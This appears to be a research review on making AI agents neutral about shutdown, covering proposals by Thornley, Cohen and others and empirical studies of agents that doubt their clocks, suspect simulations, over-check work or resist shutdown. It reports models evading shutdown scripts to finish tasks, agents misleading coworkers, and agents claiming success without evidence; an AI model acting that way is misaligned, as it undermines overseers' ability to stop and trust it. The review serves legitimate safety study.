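Suppose an agent can either deposit \$1 in its user's account at the first step or make an investment that pays \$3 at the second step if the agent is still running. If the agent gives equal weight to running for one step and running for two, depositing the dollar scores $1+1=2$ and investing scores $0+3=3$, so it invests. Thornley uses this example to show that a neutral agent can plan for the long term. But the agent would also invest if it were 99% likely to stop after the first step.

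### What a neutral agent would still check

A coffee robot that is neutral about how long it runs wouldn't charge the spare battery. Charging takes effort however long the run lasts, and it only makes longer runs more likely. But the robot still has reason to check the coffee, because checking can affect how well a run of a given length goes.

Suppose the power will go off at either 11:45 or noon. The robot has credence 0.99 in success, and a check would catch nine failures in ten but carry a penalty of 0.0005. A repair could be finished before noon, but not before 11:45. Checking is therefore worth −0.0005 if the cut-off is at 11:45 and 0.0085 if it is at noon. These values sum to 0.008, so the neutral robot checks. An ordinary maximiser that was 99% sure of the earlier cut-off would value the check at 0.00009 minus the penalty of 0.0005, so it would not check.

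Neutrality therefore doesn't end over-verification, and may increase it, because the agent gives full weight to checks that are useful only in a long life, even when a long life is unlikely. The designer can correct for this by giving longer lives less weight. In the example, the robot stops checking if noon counts less than a seventeenth as much as 11:45. These weights act like a forecast of how long the robot will run, except that the robot doesn't revise them when it looks at a clock.

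A warning of shutdown needn't change what the agent does either. Suppose an alarm that is right 99% of the time tells the investing agent that it will stop after the first step. The agent still gives both lengths some probability, so the two sums remain 2 and 3, and it invests, almost certainly for nothing. If it chooses one step at a time, it has no reason to pay for the alarm. But if it can commit to a plan beforehand, it can choose "take the dollar if the alarm sounds, and otherwise invest", which scores 0.99 at the short length and 2.98 at the long one, a total of 3.97. It would then give up nearly a dollar at one of the lengths to have the alarm. Thornley wants agents to be able to commit to plans, because this protects agents with incomplete preferences from being talked into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Such an agent may therefore want to know when it will stop, though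 it still won't pay to change the time.

The design also needs someone else to end the run. Thornley notes that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hasten shutdown or to delay it. If pressing its own off-switch takes a second that the robot could spend on the coffee, it has no reason to press. The design can therefore produce a robot that leaves the wall timer alone, but not one that switches itself off when the job is done.

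Thornley discusses some exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. An agent might also build helpers if they are useful however long it runs. Helpers that are exact copies will be neutral too, and making capable helpers that aren't neutral would probably require training them, which people could watch for. This eases the worry about helpers that resist shutdown, but exact copies could still keep checking as long as nobody turns them off.

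The agent's beliefs matter again in another exception. Suppose the paperclip agent treats surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence that it is powerful, and so expects 10 paperclips if it resists and stops late. Resisting then scores $0+10$ and allowing shutdown scores $1+3$, so with equal weights it resists. Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of avoiding shutdown by only 0.0001. This reply seems plausible where resisting takes effort, but less so where one easy action, such as copying a file, would be enough.

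### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to have these preferences. Each agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. In the main example, a run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The coins are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the best the agent can do is collect the 2 in a short run or the 3 in a long one.

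The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and its reward for a coin depends on which lengths it has already chosen. A coin of value $c$ in run number $i$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier runs with the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run twice will have its reward on the third run multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses long again, and by about 1.11 if it chooses short. It can't tell which run it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate. Thornley and his co-authors prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible within it.

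The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths equally often. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time. The others pressed it about half the time, collected the right coin whether or not they pressed it, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. In another grid, the researchers kept one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10 without adjusting the reward for the difference. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 throughout, which means the agent chose its less favored length at least 11% of the time.

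Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and four language models in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*. They had found that the order of the options partly explained some of their earlier language-model results, so they reran those experiments with larger models and randomised the order. Each training question described a task and let the model choose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. Before training, the models nearly always chose the same shutdown time, with neutrality between 0.03 and 0.23. After training, neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, and the models still nearly always chose the better work for whichever shutdown time they picked.

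The harder test was whether the models would refuse to give up score to make a later shutdown more likely. In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with work scoring 3, and a 35% chance of a later one, with work scoring 9. It can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25% but also reduces both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximiser writes it and a neutral agent doesn't. In a follow-up test, the gain in expected score was smaller. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the models sacrificed score to influence shutdown, for models trained with an ordinary reward and with the new one.

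| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, new | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

The training moved all four models in the intended direction but left them well short of neutral, since each still paid in about two thirds of its answers or more on the main test. General randomness doesn't explain the change well, because two models fell below 50% on the follow-up test and all four still made sensible choices on most control questions. The questions included every probability and score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral model would look for that information itself.

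### A sealed room

In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed another way to remove the agent's reason to interfere. Their agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The two exchange messages, and the operator enters a reward. The door opens only after the operator presses a button that ends the episode. The agent tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode.

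The agent may know a lot about the outside world and could affect it through what the operator remembers. But those effects come after the door opens, when the agent has already received all the reward it cares about. If it tried to persuade the operator to build it a data centre next week, the persuasion would take time and the data centre would add nothing to this episode's reward. The agent therefore has no reason to check whether the world outside is real or what people will do with its work. It does have reason to find out what the operator rewards and, if further messages are likely to bring more reward, to keep the operator from leaving.

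All this depends on the agent having the right model of where its reward comes from. It might instead learn that its reward is whatever number the computer's records show for the episode a week after it ends. If nobody has changed the records, this model fits past episodes as well as the right one. But it gives the agent a reason to get somebody outside to change the records.

Suppose that getting the records changed would bring an agent 5 units of reward if the wrong model were true, and that persuading the operator to arrange the change would lose the agent 0.1 units in the current episode. An agent that averaged over both models would try to persuade the operator if it gave the wrong model a credence above 2%. Cohen and his co-authors avoid this by having the agent plan with only the most probable model, so a small doubt has no effect on its choice. This resembles the rule of ignoring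 small probabilities, except that the agent ignores even a 40% doubt if the leading model has 60%.

The agent must still end up ranking the right model first. The proposal penalises models for using more memory because it assumes that accurately modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. With a strong enough penalty, the agent eventually settles on a model in which outside events can't affect its reward. That guarantee applies in the long run and to an idealised learner, and it doesn't specify how many episodes the agent needs before it is safe. The assumption about memory could also be false for a real system, whose compressed knowledge of the room may not be separate from its knowledge of the outside world.

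### Planning on an assumption

Soares and his co-authors, in their 2015 work on the shutdown problem, examined a method called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed. The agent has one utility function, $U_N$, for normal operation and another, $U_S$, for when someone has pressed the shutdown button. After a press, it also receives a correction that makes up any difference between the two. If the agent first takes action $a$, the correction is

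$$\theta(a)=E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]-E[U_S\mid a,\text{press}].$$

Let $p$ be the chance of a press, which may depend on $a$. The agent's expected utility is then

$$(1-p)\,E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}]+p\,\big(E[U_S\mid a,\text{press}]+\theta(a)\big)=E[U_N\mid a,\text{no press}].$$

The agent's score no longer depends on the chance of a button press, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing one. It also has no reason to investigate whether anyone is about to press the button.

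The drawback is that the agent acts as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a press would make the coffee robot freeze in the corridor and spill hot coffee, which its owner counts as a loss of 0.2. Carrying the cup in a closed box would prevent the spill, but the extra effort counts as a loss of 0.01. The robot leaves the box behind even if a press is almost certain, because the correction fully compensates it for the spill. Thornley and colleagues point out that such an agent has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. It also wouldn't repair a broken button, so it falls short of what Soares and his co-authors wanted.

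A neutral robot with the same preferences would take the box. The box is worth $0.2-0.01=0.19$ if the run ends in the corridor and −0.01 if it continues, which sum to 0.18 with equal weights. Neither robot gains by changing the chance of a press, but the neutral one prepares for a short run as well as a long one.

Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning, proposed in 2021, applies the same idea to the agent's world model. The agent learns as accurate a model of the world as it can. The designer's code then makes a second model with deliberate differences from the first. The agent works out which action would be best in this altered world and performs it in the real one. For the coffee robot, the altered world could be one that ends at noon. The robot would then make no plans for the afternoon, even if it were quite sure that the afternoon would come.

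The assumption that the world ends at noon isn't one of the robot's beliefs, so evidence can't overturn it and the robot has nothing to gain by checking it. This is an advantage over deceiving the agent. An agent deceived into believing that shutdown was impossible might discover the truth, and Thornley and colleagues add that such a belief could lead it to other false beliefs that make it less capable.

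Under Holtman's approach, the designer still has to make the right change to the robot's model of the world. People can find and alter the variable for the time or the button in a model they wrote by hand, but it may not be clear where that variable is in a large neural network. If the altered world ends when the robot's clock reads noon, a wrong clock will still make the robot stop planning too early or too late. A robot unsure of its other beliefs will also still check the coffee during the morning. The altered model can make the robot careless too, because a robot that makes no plans for the afternoon has no reason to turn off the coffee machine before it stops, unless the designer gives it a separate one. If the robot is still running at 12:05, it has nothing left to plan, so something outside the plan has to turn it off.

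### What neutrality gives up

Thorstad argues that an owner would give up a lot by making an agent neutral. He compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for it, he would be better off having kept the money. This reasoning fails because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that does the best it can for each possible length of its life ignores that it could do more by making its life longer.

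His example is a grid in which a run lasts two steps and pressing a button adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent that chooses each length half the time averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5. The gap grows without limit as the long run offers more coins.

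Thornley would reply that agents choose a length at random only when they are certain how long each option will last, which won't happen in the real world. But an agent that doesn't choose at random can still do badly. If pressing the button takes a step that the agent could otherwise use to collect coins, a neutral agent that is unsure how long it will run leaves the button alone and usually ends up with a single coin. In an example much like the tax dodger, Thornley discusses a man who offers to protect your car for \$10. Refusing is a mistake if you would rather pay and keep your windscreen than save the money and lose the windscreen. Thornley says a neutral agent doesn't make this mistake, because it doesn't prefer a long run with more paperclips to a short one with fewer. This defends the agent against the charge of irrationality, but Thorstad's complaint also concerns the owner, who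 may well prefer the longer run.

But the owner can often choose the length. If she wants both coins, she can set the run to five steps, and a neutral agent will collect both. The agent is less useful on jobs where she can't predict how much time it needs and wants it to arrange more for itself. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness by comparing the agent only with others that ran for equally long. They acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by usefulness, and they plan to test the ordinary kind. On their measure, their neutral neural-network agents did 11 to 17% better than the ordinary ones on new grids, possibly because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

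Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the sacrifice. He examines whether agents would resist shutdown when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, and finds that the main arguments don't show they would without further assumptions. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it on command. Similarly, a request to shut down tells an agent that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will distinguish between carrying on before and after such a request. Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit its training. Thorstad thinks this is implausible, since a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino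 one.

Thornley could accept much of this. He expects developers to try first to make agents that do what people want, and then to make them averse to resisting shutdown. Neutrality is his third safeguard, in case the rewards are wrong or the agent learns the wrong lesson from them. It can be worth having even if the first two will probably succeed. How much performance to give up for it depends on how likely they are to fail and how much damage would follow, and Thorstad argues that nobody has yet supported a high estimate.

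Making agents stop out of respect for a request would also solve the problem of the robot that keeps checking the coffee, because its owner could tell it that the coffee is fine. But whether the robot stopped would again depend on its beliefs, this time about whether its owner is right.

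## Do present AI agents question their clocks, their surroundings and their orders to stop?

Most present AI agents are language models that can run commands, read files or operate other software. Researchers have recorded these agents doubting the date, suspecting that they are in a simulation, continuing after an order to stop and checking the same answer repeatedly. Few of these observations are directly relevant to the argument about bounded tasks. To support it, an agent would have to believe that its task was finished and then look for information because the result might change what it did next. An agent that doubts its clock but never checks it doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one that disobeys an order to stop because its task is unfinished.

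### Signs of a simulation

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put language models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. The study is mainly about hostile messages, but in early experiments the agents worked out that the habitat wasn't real. The equipment had been idle before they took over, so its first readings were all zero, and one agent reported that the simulation "has not ticked". Sensor timestamps counted up from zero instead of giving a date, and two consecutive readings could show the same time. The crew had placeholder names. One agent identified the simulator from its sensor names and reporting conventions.

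Habdank removed these cues. The plant now ran for 24 simulated hours before the agent arrived, the timestamps became calendar dates, and the clock moved forward slightly with every tool call (a command the agent sends to other software). In the 672 episodes analysed afterwards, only three of the agents' reports contained words such as "simulation", and in those three the agent never claimed to be in one.

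The results were different in the agents' reasoning traces, the text that some models produce while working out what to do. Before any hostile message arrived, Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulated" in 54 of 72 episodes, and the older Grok 4.6 did so in 11 of 140. For the three versions of GPT-6, the share ranged from 3% to 34%. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no traces to check. Counting words is also a rough method, since an agent might write "simulated" when it is only thinking about a model of the plant.

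These agents mostly drew their conclusions from readings they had to take anyway, and there is no sign that they gave anything up to find out more. In one early episode, which Habdank excluded from the analysis, an agent read files outside its workspace, found a hostile message labelled as test material, and refused to follow it. The information affected how that agent acted, though an agent may open a file for many reasons. Keeping a crew alive also isn't a task an agent can finish and then check.

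Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, distinguish between suspecting a test and noticing how a simulated environment runs. In their experiment, five agents share a simulated office chat and must assign staff to two projects before a 10:00 deadline. The researchers used language models to judge the reasoning of 350 agents across 70 runs, and the first pass flagged 140 of them. But many of the flagged sentences were simply true, such as an agent's remark that it wakes up when a message arrives, and only 38% treated the world as artificial.

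Taraz and colleagues counted 90 agents (26%) that treated the situation, the people or the data as made up. Another 38 (11%) noticed only how the environment ran, mostly that its clock advanced with each tool call. Habdank had introduced a clock like this to hide that the old one sometimes stood still, so removing one cue can create another. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 agents that suspected a test, and two GLM models accounted for 30 of the 38 that noticed only the mechanics.

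One GLM agent calculated that each time it checked for new messages, the clock moved about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. It was estimating how many actions it could take before a deadline. The agent worked out how its clock behaved but showed no doubt about whether the clock was right.

Suspecting a test made little visible difference to what the agents did. Taraz and colleagues mainly studied whether an agent would mislead its coworkers to protect a secret. Among agents that could do so, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test misled others (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Most of that gap came from differences in which models were in each group. On this evidence, the suspicious agents would have gained little by finding out whether they were right.

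Agents can also make the opposite mistake. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about agents that were interacting with real people on the real internet. These agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence against it. A reliable check could have been very valuable, at least to an agent that cared about the harm it might do in the real world.

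### Disbelieving the date

A language model learns from text that ends at some date, so it can mistake the present for the future. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model refused to believe that the year was 2025. Karpathy's word did not convince it, but it changed its mind when it saw the year for itself, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

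The same model could keep working despite its doubt. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post by someone who had used it to edit a newsletter about recent events, quotes a summary of its reasoning. The model decided to treat the text as fiction set in 2025, then worked on its flow and clarity. That is a reasonable response if the date doesn't affect the editing, but a poor one if the job includes checking facts.

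Such doubt may be a side effect of training. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present*, another post about the model's reasoning, wonders whether it comes from training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. These attacks can include odd claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to resist them might also doubt a date that is surprising but true. This is a guess, but it would explain the doubt without assuming that it serves a goal.

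*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied the date given to two small Llama models, whose standard instructions state both the current date and the date their knowledge ends. When the researchers set the current date to 1941, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 18.8 percentage points. When they kept 1941 but changed the stated end of the model's knowledge to 1900, the whole loss disappeared. So, at least on this test, the contradiction between the two dates caused the loss, rather than 1941 itself. On an instruction-following test with the date set to 1963, the same change reduced the loss from 20.8 points to 5.2.

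For both models, whenever a date lowered accuracy on a test by at least 10 points, the model refused to answer or questioned the date in 11–52% of its responses. The date made no sense, and doubting it made the models' answers worse, whereas an agent that checked its clock for the sake of its task would do so to get better results.

### Orders to stop

The best-known experiments on shutdown interrupt an agent in the middle of its work. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

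Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task, and 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Thorstad objects that the experiment covers a single harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

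In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a similar set-up to examine the reasons for such behavior. They counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so even a brief look around counted as non-compliance. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro over 1,000 episodes in each condition.

| Instructions about shutdown | When the notice came | Immediate compliance |
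|---|---|---|
| None | During the task | 7% |
| A notice may come, and the model must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | During the task | 100% |
| None | After the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

When the model didn't comply, it often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script. Reading the script is perhaps the closest these experiments come to checking a belief about shutdown for the sake of a goal, because the script's contents could affect whether the model managed to submit its answers. But the model hadn't yet achieved that goal. In the version with a warning, whenever the model didn't comply, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing progress.

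The model also suspected a trick. Without a warning, it wondered whether the notice was part of the real challenge in roughly 300 episodes, a third of those in which it did not comply. With a warning, it did so in roughly 140 episodes, which were 89% of a much smaller non-compliant group. The warning therefore made this kind of non-compliance rarer, even though its share rose.

The condition in the last row of the table comes closest to testing a finished task. Gemini complied in all 1,000 episodes, so we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of non-compliance was below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 episodes each. But the models had handed in their answers and then received an explicit order to stop. If they could no longer correct anything, even an expected-utility maximiser would have gained nothing by checking, so this result doesn't count against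 the over-verification argument.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explain models' resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. It found that the clearer wording from Schlatter's team worked less well than its own wording, even in its own set-up, and took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. A commenter replied that clear instructions may outweigh the thought "I can't finish if I'm off" without removing it. Another answered that this thought concerns the present task, differs from a general tendency to stay on, and is enough to explain the results. If so, the motive to resist should end when the task does, unless the model still doubts that it has finished.

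### Checking an answer again

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, check their own work a great deal. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied four such models on four sets of maths problems, using GPT-5 to classify the steps. Steps that monitored or questioned the model's own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. In one model, 40–58% of these steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

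Rechecks that rarely find mistakes aren't necessarily excessive. A check that finds a mistake one time in ten can be well worth making, and the coffee robot's first check was worthwhile even though it was far less likely to find one. There is better evidence of excess from an experiment in which Long and colleagues interrupted rechecks of a kind that had rarely found mistakes before. The models produced up to 20.3% less text with about the same accuracy. These rechecks came before the final answer, so the result shows unnecessary checking during a task, not after it.

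*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) looked at checks that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, made after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones, so it would have done better to stop after answering, even ignoring the compute that checking used. An expected-utility maximiser that knew it had QwQ's record would have left its answers alone.

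Checking can be much more useful for agents that do practical work on a computer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that carried out tasks by typing commands. After an agent produced a complete solution, it checked that solution in 99.53% of cases. Its work after that point raised accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points. All ten agents ran inside the same supporting software, which may have encouraged them to check.

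The checks were also unreliable. The agents detected only 61% of wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When a check found nothing wrong, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. An agent that knew this would have good reason to check again with a different method, so poor checking was a bigger concern for these agents than excessive checking.

Some agents fail to notice that they have finished. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls it a "termination miss" when an agent keeps reasoning or using tools after giving its final answer, whether or not it is checking something. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs for blind users, failures to recognise when to stop accounted for 19% of partly completed attempts (410 of 2,148). That figure includes agents that stopped too early. One agent had to add a sheet to a spreadsheet. It did so,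 but didn't declare the task done and kept adding more sheets. The extra sheets spoiled the result, and a single look at the spreadsheet would have given it a reason to stop.

Other agents declare success without enough evidence. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent report completion only if its record of the work supports every claim in its answer. The comparison system, which lacked the rule, stopped on unsupported answers in 40 of 66 cases. Agents with the rule never did, and they completed slightly more of the tasks where the evidence was available. But the rule relies on the record, so it would accept an answer based on a wrong clock or a simulated office.

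### Habit or calculation?

A model may recheck its work because training has rewarded rechecking, without estimating how much a particular check would help. Reinforcement learning makes behavior more frequent when it tends to earn reward. Suppose a model gets every easy problem right and 80% of the hard ones, and rechecking raises its accuracy on the hard ones to 90%. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that rechecks everything scores as well as one that rechecks only the hard problems, so training does not favor rechecking selectively.

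One of Long and colleagues' more surprising findings is that all four models questioned their own reasoning most often on MATH500, a problem set that is easier than some of the others. An agent that weighed each check should generally check less where mistakes are rarer, if it can tell where that is. Long and colleagues also point out that models already reflect occasionally before reinforcement learning, which makes them do it much more often.

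Models can also learn to check by imitation. Luo and colleagues had a weaker model produce a solution, then instructed a stronger one to verify it, repair any defects and check again. They kept the runs that ended in a correct solution, deleted the instructions and trained the weaker model to reproduce what the stronger one had done. Accuracy rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Selecting runs by their final solution keeps unnecessary checks of already correct solutions as well as useful checks, so the trained model can learn both, and it will check without being asked.

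A habit of checking can still have the effects that the over-verification argument describes, such as wasting computing or spoiling a finished job. But the two explanations differ on what would reduce the checking. An agent that calculates whether to check should stop checking if checks take more resources or repair becomes impossible, while a habit may continue until someone trains it away.

### A direct test

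An experiment could separate these explanations by giving an agent a task that it can finish and letting it give up points to check its work. For example, the agent copies 32 readings into a table, and the software sometimes corrupts an entry without warning. The experimenter truthfully tells the agent how often this happens. A correct table earns 100 points. If the table contains an error, each check finds it nine times in ten. Checks never give false alarms, and the agent loses no points for repairing the errors it finds.

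The agent also needs a clear way to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed the software developers use to run agents. In OpenAI's software, a run ends when the model writes text of the right type without calling a tool. Others give the model a special command for its final answer, and many limit the number of turns in case the model never stops. A special command suits this experiment best because using it is clearly a choice to end the run, whereas a model might end the run by accident with an ordinary sentence.

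The experimenter can then vary the chance of a hidden error and the penalty for each check. The table shows how many checks in a row each kind of agent would make before stopping if no check found anything.

| Chance of a hidden error | Maximiser, 0.5 points a check | Maximiser, 5 points a check | Satisficer that wants to be 99.5% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
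| 50% | 3 | 2 | 3 |

At the lower penalty, the maximiser and the satisficer behave identically, so varying the doubt alone wouldn't tell them apart. Raising the penalty to 5 points would, because only the maximiser responds to it. With no penalty, the maximiser should keep checking until it reaches the turn limit. An agent acting from habit might make two checks in every row, whatever the penalty. In another condition, the experimenter could lock the table before offering the check. The maximiser should then stop immediately, since it can't repair anything.

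The same design would work for clocks. The agent would have a job with a deadline and a clock with a stated chance of being ten minutes fast, and it could pay to see a second clock. It should pay only when the second reading could change its plan. To test whether agents question their surroundings, the experimenter could say that some runs are rehearsals whose tables don't count, and let the agent pay to learn whether this run is one before it decides whether to check the table.

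Points may mean nothing to a language model, so the experimenter should first confirm that it reliably chooses more points over fewer when nothing else is at stake. The experimenter should also vary the wording of the instructions, because a few extra sentences changed Gemini's compliance a lot. The experiment should measure what the agent spends points on rather than what it writes about its doubts, because Habdank's agents rarely mentioned a simulation in their reports, even when they had mentioned one in their reasoning.
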